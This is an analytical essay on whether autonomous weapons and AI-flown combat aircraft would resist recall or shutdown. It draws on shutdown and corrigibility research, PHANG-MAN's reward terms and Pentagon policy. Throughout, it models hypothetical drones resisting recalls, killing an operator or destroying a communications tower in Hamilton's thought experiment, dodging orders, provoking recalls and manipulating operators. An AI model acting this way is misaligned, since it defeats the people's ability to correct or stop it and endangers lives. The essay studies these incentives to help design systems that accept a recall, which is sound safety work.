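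Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training in a 2023 result, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have made it behave perfectly in training. Under that assumption, in a situation that training never covered, the agent is no more likely to choose shutdown than any alternative, and it will probably avoid shutdown because there are more alternatives. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, because they have learned something about theft, and he thinks leading AI systems generalise in much the same way.

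For a weapon, the disagreement is about whether a munition that obeyed recalls in training over a desert would also obey one over a city, from a new operator, late in a mission. Obedience in training seems to be at least some evidence that it would, but assuming that it always would is careless when the munition carries a warhead. An army could learn a good deal by testing.

### Goals that end when the operator says so

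The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects an earlier step in the argument. In an essay for the website Human Progress, he calls the argument "too clever by half" and says it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". People and animals have goals that persist across situations, which he attributes to evolution, but a machine's goal can be conditional and limited in time. He proposes instructing the machine to pursue its task only while it is running and subject at all times to further instructions, with a clause that sets its reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

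Boudry objects to Omohundro's chess example that no chess program will resist being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. This is true of existing chess programs, but they search only through moves on a board, so they couldn't protect their plugs however much they valued winning. Omohundro's robot makes plans about the room it stands in, including the person by the socket. A real Harpy differs from the planning munition in the table in the same way. We can therefore infer little about machines that plan about their surroundings from the fact that chess programs don't resist shutdown.

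The discussion under the essay on Human Progress includes an example closer to loitering munitions. A commenter imagines an intelligent killer drone, with a body and real agency, that is simply instructed to find its target and blow itself up, and asks where the instinct for self-preservation is in that. The commenter is almost certainly Boudry, because replies in the same vein call the essay "my piece". A reader answered that such a drone "*is* self-preserving, until it isn't", because it can't explode before it reaches the target. Boudry replied that it merely carries out a strategy with constraints, and that it doesn't care about being switched off if someone overrules the original instruction.

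The reader has the stronger argument in the first exchange. A drone that avoids gunfire on the way to its target has a survival drive in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour, and the first two rows of the table show this drive appearing and then disappearing. Boudry is right that the drone has no final goal of surviving, but Omohundro and Bostrom never said it would.

His claim about overruling the drone is more important, and it depends on what the instruction was. If it was "destroy the launcher unless we recall you", and the machine counts a recalled mission as no worse than a completed one, then recall no longer sets *q* to 0. Obeying is worth as much as carrying on, so the machine has no incentive to resist. This is a good answer to the argument because it removes the assumption that a recall is a failure. If the instruction was simply "destroy the launcher", as in Boudry's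 example, it doesn't include a condition that a later order cancels the mission, so the drone's indifference to a recall has to come from somewhere else in its design.

The clause about zero reward doesn't give the lone munition a reason to obey a recall if being recalled still counts as failure. Obeying is then worth 0, while resisting undetected and carrying on is worth 80. If the designers always detect resistance and set its reward to zero, resisting is also worth 0, and the machine has no reason to prefer either. If they detect it nine times in ten, resisting is worth 8 on average, so the machine does better by resisting. It could also fly behind a hill so that the order never arrives, which the designers might not have listed as resistance. Giving obedience some positive value would break the tie, but it brings other problems.

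Time limits also reduce the risk of a takeover. A munition with 15 minutes of fuel, and a goal that expires when the fuel runs out, gains nothing from a plan that takes a week to produce results, and taking over the world would take much longer. The munition still has a reason to resist a recall in the fifth minute, so a short deadline discourages the pursuit of power more than it discourages disobedience. Time limits offer less protection when a system runs a campaign lasting months.

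Another reader raised the problem behind Singer's remark on self-educating software, that the objective a machine learns in training may not match the reward its designers specified. Thorstad describes a simple case from a 2022 experiment, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves. In a setting with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Boudry says designers should write "unless we recall you" into a machine's goal, but a trained machine may not learn that condition.

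Boudry also thinks designers should reject Asimov's third law, which Murphy and Woods wanted to strengthen, and should make AI indifferent to shutdown by authorized people. A robot that avoids stairwells but lets its operator switch it off could satisfy both sides. Boudry grants that an AI would need long-term plans, stable aims and self-preservation to take over the world. He denies only that greater intelligence would produce these traits, which leaves open whether people will build them in because they are useful.

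### An agent that might want anything

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis. He supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random and works out which choices a rational agent would then tend to make. He finds some biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and give it more choices later.

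Self-preservation is not among them. Gallow concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to this agent choosing to promote its own survival. One reason to expect something like this result is that desires picked at random can favour a world without the agent as easily as a world with it. For example, the agent might most want a certain bridge to be empty of machines while it is standing on that bridge itself.

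This weakens any claim that we can predict self-preservation without knowing what an agent wants. It has little bearing on the munition, because people choose a weapon's goal rather than picking it at random. Once we know that the mission is to destroy a launcher, and that the launcher will survive if the munition crashes, we can work out the munition's incentive to avoid crashing. Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that if a goal requires an agent to keep working for some time, shutting the agent down early lowers the chance of reaching it, and that this argument needs no assumption about how possible goals are distributed.

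Bostrom's thesis was attractive because it was meant to allow predictions about systems whose goals we don't know, but this reply works only if we know the goal at least roughly. That limit usually matters little to military planners when they write the mission themselves, but it matters much more when the system has learned its aims in training.

Gallow's bias towards keeping present desires, which is Bostrom's point about unchanged goals, gives some cause for concern because it bears more directly on a recall than self-preservation does. The bias towards more choices gives some comfort, since it need not lead to a takeover. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

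### Agents that care about more than the mission

Thorstad's main objection is to how Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that some things are useful for many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. We can't predict what an agent with several goals will do just from what is useful for one of them. A takeover would also require agents to pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity, and few people want even a small fraction of that much power.

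The formula can accommodate this objection. Suppose the munition also values obeying its operator and loses *D* in value if it disobeys a recall. It resists only if *G*(*p* − *q*) is greater than *D*. With *D* at 10, a munition in a group of ten accepts a recall, but a lone munition doesn't. With *D* at 90, both accept. Since *p* − *q* can't exceed 1, any *D* above *G* would make the munition accept a recall in every situation the formula covers. Thorstad is therefore right that the usefulness of survival doesn't settle what the machine will do, which depends on the weight it gives to its other goals.

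Thorstad applies the same reasoning to shutdown. To show that an agent will resist, defenders of the argument must show that survival serves its whole set of goals, weighted by importance. He says they have not supplied the assumptions this requires. Resistance is even harder to show when people request the shutdown to prevent a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

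How reassuring this is depends on the machine. Thorstad's bank robber has a full set of human concerns, and a weapon may have very few. Engineers building a narrow targeting system might well measure its success only by the targets it destroys and leave everything else to the operator. Thorstad grants that rewards can go badly wrong when designers have to write them as simple fixed instructions, but he thinks more capable systems would understand moral reasons and human instructions too well for that. He reports that a language model refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. A Harpy could not provide even this evidence, but the model gave up nothing by refusing in conversation, so its refusal is modest evidence of what such a system would do with control of real equipment.

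The objection is therefore weakest for the simplest weapons, which are also the least able to plan. The machine to worry about is an intermediate one that can recognize that a recall would end its mission and has few goals besides completing it. It is uncertain whether armies will build many of these, but a designer who wants a very effective weapon has some reason to develop something closer to one.

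Clark concedes to critics of this kind that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction", and claims only the incentive. That seems to be as much as the argument supports. If a munition plans and its designers have given it no reason to obey, an incentive of 80 means they shouldn't count on obedience, though it doesn't show that the munition will disobey.

### A recall as news

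A planning machine might also accept a recall because of the information it carries, which the bare formula leaves out. People usually cancel an attack because they have learned something. Thorstad argues that an agent should therefore treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would go badly. Suppose a recall makes it likely that the "launcher" is a school bus, and the munition's goals include sparing civilians. If the value of success then falls from 100 to −100, the incentive to continue becomes −80, so the recall itself has given the munition a strong reason to turn back.

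Thorstad makes the point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In 2024, Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects to do worse. The theorem takes the agent's preferences as given, so it avoids the trouble with counting arrangements of rewards. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button and cares only about what follows. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked. The request changes the dog's preference, and an agent that respects people's wishes could be the same.

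Clark accepts that the incentive can reverse for an agent that is uncertain about its objective and treats human intervention as a source of correction. His argument covers only agents that regard their objective as settled and learn nothing from an override. A munition whose goal is to destroy one set of coordinates would be such an agent, and news about a school bus would not change that goal.

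Recall orders are also less reliable in war, because the enemy has good reason to fake them. If a planning munition estimates a 40 percent chance that a recall is fake, it will give the order less weight. The reader who debated Boudry on Human Progress imagined a machine that models the world and begins to doubt its orders, asking "Did I really hear that command?" He was thinking of a drone whose doubts stop it from blowing up. Similar doubts could lead a drone to ignore a recall, and the more its mission depended on continuing, the more it would gain by accepting them.

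## Combat aircraft trained, priced and permitted to protect themselves

A planning munition would have to work out for itself that surviving helps its mission. Engineers who write software for combat aircraft usually build self-protection in, because an aircraft lost in the first minute achieves nothing and one that returns can fly again. Their work directly tests the first step in Singer's argument, that designers of military robots do not want them to have a survival drive.

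### How a program learns to dogfight

Many air-combat programs learn by *reinforcement learning*. The program flies a simulated aircraft and many times a second receives a number, called the reward, based on what is happening in the fight. At first it moves the controls more or less at random. The training software then adjusts it so that actions followed by high total rewards become more likely. After enough simulated fights, it may fly very well without having been told how. The engineers steer this process mainly through the reward, so the way they calculate it shows whether they asked for self-protection.

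The best-known trial of such programs was the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in 2020. Eight teams entered software that flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gunfights at close range. Some entries followed hand-written rules and others had learned everything they did. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest's rules and the design of PHANG-MAN, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin's program, which came second.

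In these fights, an aircraft did damage without firing, whenever it held its opponent inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, at 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3000 − *d*)/2500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so it was greatest at 500 feet and fell to nothing at 3,000. A fight ended after 300 seconds or when one aircraft had no health left. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost.

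On the last day, each of the four best teams could fight a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course up to five times. PHANG-MAN won 5–0. Heron Systems, a small company that had beaten Lockheed Martin in the final, also won 5–0 in a match that DARPA streamed online.

Heron's program did much of its damage by flying straight at the human pilot and hitting him just before the two aircraft passed each other. Pilots who discussed the match had two explanations. Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks, because aircraft that close nose to nose can easily collide, so pilots get little practice at making or escaping them. The program could also aim more precisely than a person can. The simulator helped by giving each program its opponent's exact position, without the errors of a real sensor.

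PHANG-MAN also made head-on attacks, even though its published scoring rules show that its designers cared a good deal about whether it stayed in the air. Such attacks therefore don't necessarily indicate indifference to survival, though they look like it and would seem to support Singer's view.

### Points for not being shot

The contest's own reward counted only the damage that a program did to its opponent. A program trained on that reward alone would have the same kind of reason to survive as a planning munition, and that reason would also disappear at the end. If one more hit would destroy the opponent, the program would lose no reward by being destroyed at the same moment.

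Lockheed Martin's engineers found this reward too rare to learn from, because an untrained program hardly ever gets an opponent into a 2-degree cone. They added other reward terms, drawing on advice from fighter pilots. Their system, PHANG-MAN, consists of three flying programs that they trained separately and a selector that chooses among them ten times a second. The table shows the most that each term can add to or subtract from the reward in a single step, for the selector and for one of the flying programs, the conservative shooter.

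| Situation | Conservative shooter | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent is in its sights | +3 | +5 |
| It is in the opponent's sights | −3 | −5 |
| It is flying too low | −4 | −4 |
| Its nose points away from the opponent | −1 | −1 |

The penalties for flying low and for being in the opponent's sights both encourage staying in the air. For the conservative shooter, the penalty for flying too low is larger than the reward for hitting the opponent.

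The formulas behind these numbers also leave a margin of safety, so Lockheed Martin was training its program to avoid danger before the danger could do any harm. The gun cannot hurt anything beyond 3,000 feet, but the conservative shooter still loses nearly the full 3 points if an opponent has it lined up at 3,500. It earns points only when its nose is within about 1 degree of the opponent, but starts losing them when the opponent's nose comes within about 2 degrees of it. The low-flying penalty is almost complete at 1,200 feet, well above the floor at which the aircraft would lose.

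The way the engineers picked their entry also favored self-protection. They compared thirteen versions of the selector, each in 300 test fights, and entered the one with the largest surplus of wins over losses, which had won 191 and lost 57. A version that was often shot down had little chance of selection, whatever its reward had been.

It is hard to say how much each penalty contributed. A version of the selector with no low-flying penalty lost 3 of its 300 fights by flying too low, and a later version with the penalty also lost 3 that way. But the flying programs underneath had all already learned to avoid the ground, so this comparison cannot show what a program would do if it had never been penalised for flying low.

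Self-protection was useful to engineers who wanted their simulated F-16 to win a contest, even though losing the aircraft cost them nothing. Singer could rightly object that this has little to do with valuing a machine, but that makes the example a bigger problem for his argument, because it shows a reason for self-protection that doesn't depend on the machine's price.

These scoring rules also help explain the head-on attacks. When two aircraft approach each other at 2,000 feet, each with the other perfectly in its sights, the conservative shooter earns 3 points a step and loses 3. It comes out ahead only if it aims better than its opponent, which fits what the pilots said about the winner. None of PHANG-MAN's scoring terms penalises a head-on collision. One of the flying programs did lose points for getting too close, but only when it was chasing an opponent from behind and might overshoot.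 PHANG-MAN thus had a survival drive in the broad sense, but unlike a human pilot's fear, the drive didn't extend to head-on collisions, because its engineers had scored only the dangers of gunfire and the ground.

### In real aircraft

DARPA then moved learned programs into the X-62A, an F-16 the Air Force had rebuilt for software to fly. The programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. Engineers made more than 100,000 line changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the program off at any moment, but DARPA said they never had to during a dogfight. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft.

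Simulated F-16s can collide without hurting anyone, but the X-62A carried two people, and there were also people in the opposing aircraft. The test team could not accept a program that ignored collisions, so it needed more self-protection than a simulated contest required. The safety pilots protected the same lives by being ready to take over. In this case, self-protection and obedience to a recall served the same purpose, and the same team was responsible for both.

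The successors are uncrewed jets that the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. They are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry missiles or sensors for them. General Atomics flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril followed with the YFQ-44A that October. Having no crew on board removes one strong reason for building an aircraft to protect itself. Whether the Air Force still wants it to do so depends largely on the aircraft's price.

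### What it costs to lose one

Military buyers sort uncrewed aircraft by the losses they expect. *Attritable* aircraft, the category above expendable, are meant for repeated use but are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some. *Survivable* aircraft are supposed to return from defended airspace, usually thanks to stealth, jamming or speed, and cost more as a result. The figures below are rough and come from public statements and budgets from 2023 to 2025.

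| Aircraft | Approximate unit cost | What a loss means to its owner |
|---|---|---|
| LUCAS, a US one-way attack drone | $35,000 | Normal use destroys it |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $25–30 million, an early target | Acceptable from time to time |
| MQ-9 Reaper, a surveillance and strike drone | $30 million | Unwelcome but tolerable |
| F-35A, a crewed fighter | $80–100 million | Serious, even if the pilot survives |

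The PackBot in Singer's story cost about as much as four LUCAS drones. Both are expendable, but LUCAS destroys itself whenever it does its job, while the PackBot was meant to come back and its owner accepted losing it to spare a person.

The same reasoning can extend to an expensive aircraft like the Reaper, which General Atomics built for skies where nobody could shoot back effectively. Between mid-March and late April 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers, worth more than $200 million. No American crew died, and the US kept flying them. Its commanders evidently thought the flights were worth the losses, so they treated the Reaper as attritable even though one costs as much as around 850 LUCAS drones. But General Atomics has also tested a pod for the Reaper that detects approaching missiles and releases decoys, which suggests that its customers do mind losing the aircraft.

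Calling a machine "expendable" is a judgement about its worth relative to the mission, and that judgement can change without any change to the machine. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft might cost as much as a Reaper, but its buyers describe losing one as acceptable because they are comparing it with an F-35 and its pilot.

An example with invented numbers shows when protection is worth buying. If a $25 million jet has a 4 percent chance of being lost on each flight, the expected loss is $1 million a flight. Defensive equipment that halves the risk saves an average of $500,000 a flight, so a $3 million set pays for itself after six flights. Protection can also be worth buying for a $35,000 drone that blows itself up on impact, but only to help it reach its target. If half of these drones reach their targets, each hit costs $70,000. If better evasion lets three-quarters of them through, the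 army can spend up to $52,500 on each drone without paying more per hit, so evasion is worth at most $17,500 a drone.

Some weapons do come close to Singer's picture. The Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require proper testing even for a system with no "survivability Key Performance Parameter", meaning no level of survivability that it has to meet. The department therefore expected the armed forces to buy some autonomous weapons without requiring them to survive.

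More capable machines will probably tend to be less expendable. Good sensors, jamming equipment and long range cost money, and an owner who has paid for them will want the aircraft back. This is a problem for the claim that expendable robots will not revolt, because the aircraft best equipped to understand its surroundings is likely to be one its owner least wants to lose. The tendency has exceptions, because software costs almost nothing to copy and a cheap airframe could carry a very capable program.

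### Permission to shoot back

Singer said in 2020 that US forces gave unmanned systems the same right of self-defence as manned ones. The written policy is narrower, but it has moved in the direction he described.

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), exempted human-supervised weapons from this review if they were used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations or platforms with people in them, and did not select people as targets. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed warship would have qualified,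 but the navy would have needed the senior officials' approval to build the same gun for an uncrewed ship.

The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) exempts "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems used to select and engage materiel targets" when their purpose is "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". *Materiel* means military equipment, such as missiles and drones. The exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets, although the targeted equipment may have people inside it.

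The new paragraph on unmanned vehicles omits a limit that still applies to crewed platforms, whose exemption covers only local defence against attacks that are time-critical or meant to overwhelm the defender by numbers. Taken literally, the new paragraph covers a weapon that protects a drone from a single slow threat, even when there is plenty of time to ask a person. The weapon also need not be aboard the vehicle it defends, so the paragraph would cover one robot boat protecting another.

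This change was limited. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement and legal review. The 2012 text did not forbid arming an unmanned ship for its own defence, and the deputy secretary could waive the senior review in an urgent case. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. He added that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The paragraph does show that Pentagon officials expected to deploy unmanned vehicles worth defending with force, and saw no need for three senior officials to review each case.

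Outsiders can't easily find out how often developers have relied on the exemption. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Engineers usually decide during that phase what a learning program is rewarded and penalized for. The directive does call for tests of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but those come after the program has finished learning.

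The 2023 text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum June 5, 2026, so the update was due by September 3. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it gives no instruction about the defence of unmanned vehicles.

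Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. An update could widen or narrow the exemption without changing paragraph 1.2.d.(3), by redefining autonomous weapons or operator supervision.

Supervision is the more important of the two terms here, and its meaning is already shifting elsewhere in the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The new text describes humans as initiating actions in today's systems, but predicts future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the doctrine's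 forecast comes true, though, the person's main role will be to notice mistakes and stop them, which will work only if the machine stops when told to.

### When self-protection becomes resistance

A defender of Singer can grant that engineers train aircraft to avoid gunfire, that owners pay to protect them and that the Pentagon lets them shoot back. These measures protect aircraft from the enemy, and an aircraft that defends itself against the enemy may still obey its owner.

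PHANG-MAN could not have planned to avoid a recall, because nothing in its inputs or controls represented an operator or an order. Its simulator supplied the position, motion and health of two aircraft, along with details such as fuel, and the program could move the ailerons, elevator and rudder and set the throttle. Its planning horizon was also very short, because its designers discounted future rewards by 1 percent a step. At 50 steps a second, all the future reward a flying program could gain counted for no more than two seconds of the highest possible reward. The selector made fewer decisions per second, so its limit was ten seconds. Rewards several minutes away would have counted for almost nothing in either.

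The directive also limits the exemption to operator-supervised weapons, which the Department of Defense defines as weapons that let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. On paper, then, a drone may defend itself against a missile only if a person can tell it to stop. The department's ethical principles also include the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

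This reply is right about existing machines. Whether it holds for a machine that can plan and knows about recalls may depend most on how the engineers count survival, and has little to do with bravery or fear.

Two patrol aircraft with 100-minute missions could be trained with different scoring rules. One loses 100 points if the enemy shoots it down, while the other gains 1 point for every minute it stays in the air over its patrol area. Both would learn to avoid missiles, and they might behave alike in a fight. They would differ if the operator recalled them after 40 minutes. If the remaining hour carried a 10 percent risk of being shot down, going home would save the first aircraft 10 points on average, which gives it a reason to return. The second aircraft would lose most of the 60 points it could still have collected, the same loss as being shot down at that moment.

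The example leaves out the rest of the mission. If the penalised aircraft also earned points for destroying a launcher, a recall could still reduce its score, as the formula for loitering munitions shows. But the example does show that an engineer can train an aircraft to protect itself without giving it a motive to resist recall, and can also create that motive by accident with a reward that looks just as harmless. Engineers could not tell the two aircraft apart by watching them evade missiles, and would have to recall both during training or testing to see how they respond.

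The learned program can also go wrong even if the scoring is sound. If training fights never include a recall, they can't teach the program to treat being told to leave differently from being shot down. It might learn to avoid only being shot down, or it might learn to avoid anything that takes it out of the fight. Its engineers wouldn't even have the kind of evidence they get when a munition obeys recalls over a desert.

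A machine can resist its operator without any such motive if it misidentifies the operator as an enemy. Suppose an unmanned ship has a gun that fires at approaching drones. Its navigation software fails and it heads for a busy harbour. The navy sends a drone to disable the engine, and the gun shoots the drone down. The ship's defences have worked as designed, and the target was materiel, as paragraph 1.2.d.(3) requires. The operator can prevent this by ordering the gun to stop, provided the order gets through. What a machine should do when its radio link fails is a separate design problem.

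Much also depends on which program has final control of the aircraft. Since 2014, F-16s in ordinary service have had a system that takes the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It overrides the pilot for a few seconds to save the aircraft. Its designers made it wait until the last possible moment before acting, and they let the pilot override it in turn. According to Pope and colleagues, flight software of this kind still follows fixed rules because people do not trust learned programs enough. If a learned program did the same job and the pilot had no override, the pilot could not tell its mistakes from disobedience.

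Armies want their machines to have some resistance to being switched off, as Singer's example of bin Laden and the switch suggested. The directive requires safeguards against tampering and against interference by unauthorized parties. The White House memorandum goes further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which troops depend. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault would be unable to stop its own product without government approval. This restriction is sensible because a supplier with a remote switch could disarm its customer in the middle of a war, but it also reduces the number of people who can stop the system.

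## The drone that attacked its operator in a story, and designs that accept a recall

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force test pilot who had worked on the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, was the service's chief of AI test and operations by 2023. That May, he spoke at a two-day Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on the future of air combat. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, reports just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Hamilton warned the audience against relying too much on AI, and the example he gave became one of the best-known stories about a military machine turning on its own side.

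In the story, an AI-controlled drone has to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator gives the final go or no-go. The drone has learned in training that destroying a site is the preferred result. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the AI "decided that 'no-go' decisions from the human were interfering with its higher mission" and attacked the operator. Hamilton added that when the trainers start taking points off for killing the operator, the drone destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

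The conference report called this "one simulated test", and within days news outlets around the world reported that an Air Force AI had killed its operator in a simulation. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, that the Air Force had never run it, and that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

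The story is therefore an argument, like Omohundro's chess robot, rather than evidence of how any real drone behaves. We can check whether the argument works.

### Points instead of survival

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but its operator refuses permission to strike three of them. The numbers here and in the worked examples below are invented.

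| What the drone does | Points at first | Points once killing the operator costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys and destroys seven sites | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and destroys all ten | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and then all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The table doesn't include the drone's survival, so removing a survival drive would not change any of the numbers. The drone could crash into the tenth site and still score 100. The expendable machine that Singer described, which has no drive to survive, would still attack the tower. A no-go cancels one attack and a recall cancels the whole mission, but both orders leave the drone with fewer points.

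The sequel about the tower shows why it is hard to fix the problem by listing forbidden acts. Each penalty blocks one way of escaping an order and leaves the others open. Boudry's clause about zero reward, for example, might not cover a munition that flies behind a hill.

The way such a drone would be trained is one reason to doubt the story as Hamilton told it. A program that learns by trial and error would first have to attack the operator by chance to learn that doing so helped. The simulator would also have to include the operator as a possible target and stop the refusals after the attack. PHANG-MAN's simulator had no operator. A machine that plans could work out the trick without trying it first, but it would need information about where its orders came from.

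The second is that killing the operator makes sense only if the drone may fire unless someone says no. If it needs a "go" for each attack, a dead operator can't give one, so the drone scores nothing after the killing. Destroying the tower would be just as useless. So whether a drone has a reason to cut itself off depends on what its designers let it do when it receives no message.

If the drone needs a "go", it still has a reason to get more of them, perhaps by making a doubtful site look certain on the operator's screen. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report a related argument from 2015 that if operators specify a system's goal incorrectly, the system could have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them to keep them from changing the goal.

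### The price of an obeyed recall

That argument comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues. A machine is *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. In Thorstad's summary of their definition, a corrigible agent also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

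The simplest way to make a machine accept a recall is to give it points for obeying. Suppose a drone would earn 80 points on average from the rest of its mission, and the designer has to decide how many points to give it for obeying a recall.

| Points for an obeyed recall | Gain from being recalled | What the drone has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −20 | Avoid the recall |
| 80 | 0 | Nothing either way |
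| 100 | +20 | Provoke a recall |

If the drone gets 60 points for accepting a recall, it would burn fuel or take risks worth up to 20 points to keep the order from arriving. If it gets 100, it does better when the operator loses confidence in it, so it might circle a school until somebody calls it home. This would be manipulation, even though the drone obeys the recall as soon as it comes.

A drone that gets exactly 80 points for accepting a recall has no reason to resist one, but it also has no reason to keep its radio working. If fixing a loose antenna takes a minute in which it could earn 1 point by searching, it will leave the antenna loose. After a while, it may be unable to receive a recall.

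A fixed reward of 80 for being recalled also works only while the rest of the mission is worth 80 to the drone. If the drone finds a second launcher, the rest of the mission may be worth 120, which gives it a reason to avoid the recall. If its camera fails and the rest of the mission is worth only 30, the drone has a reason to provoke a recall.

### Utility indifference

Soares and his colleagues examined a design called *utility indifference*, which continually recalculates the payment. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed the idea earlier.

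The agent has two measures of utility. The normal one, *U*_N, applies as long as nobody presses the shutdown button. The other, *U*_S, applies after a press and rewards shutting down properly. On a press, the agent also receives a correction:

correction = E[*U*_N, if nobody presses] − E[*U*_S, if somebody presses]

Here E means the average the agent expects, given what it has done so far. If the mission is worth 80 and a proper shutdown is worth 10, the correction is 70, so the total is also 80 if somebody presses the shutdown button. If the camera fails and the mission's value drops to 30, the correction drops to 20 and the totals still match. Once somebody has pressed the button, the correction is fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by shutting down well.

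The main objection is that an agent that expects the same total reward whether or not it is recalled has no reason to protect the recall button or fix a loose antenna that receives the signal. Soares and his colleagues acknowledged this weakness. It is more serious for an agent that builds or programs other machines. For example, a controller that writes new software for fifty munitions would lose nothing by leaving out the code that handles recalls.

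The formula also causes a problem for aircraft, which have to fly home after a recall. Because the correction compensates the agent for a bad shutdown, the agent has no incentive to prepare for a good one. A drone that needed a fifth of its fuel to get home would burn that fuel to earn one more point from searching. If it were then recalled, it would obey, but it would have to land in a field because it lacked the fuel to get home.

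A crude version of the correction brings back the incentive to provoke recalls. Suppose the mission is worth 100 on clear days and 0 on cloudy ones, for an average of 50. If the drone sends its operator alarming messages whenever it sees cloud, the operator recalls it on every cloudy day. The days without a recall are now all clear, so the formula values an uninterrupted mission at 100 and credits the drone with that amount on cloudy days too, which doubles its average. Designers who anticipate this problem can avoid it by basing the correction on what the mission would have been worth on that same cloudy day without a recall.

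### The off-switch game

A machine might have a better reason to accept a recall if it thought the operator knew something it didn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action but is unsure whether people would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once, because the human stops exactly the harmful actions.

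Suppose a drone classifies an object as a launcher, but the object may be a school bus. Hitting a launcher scores 100 points, hitting a school bus loses 100, and switching itself off scores 0. The other options have the following average scores.

| Chance that it is a launcher | Attack at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 60 | 50 |
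| 99% | 98 | 99 | 89 |

At 60 percent, the drone gains a lot by waiting, even if the human is sometimes wrong. It also has a reason to keep its radio working, since a broken radio would cut it off from the human's advice. Neither a fixed reward of 80 nor utility indifference gives it that reason.

If the drone is 99 percent confident that its action is right, a perfect human adds only 1 point, and the drone does better to ignore a fallible one. This is the main objection to relying on the off-switch game. A working recall matters most when the drone is confident and wrong, although ignoring the human would usually do no harm if the drone's confidence is justified. Operators are also more likely to make mistakes in war, when they are tired and watching delayed video.

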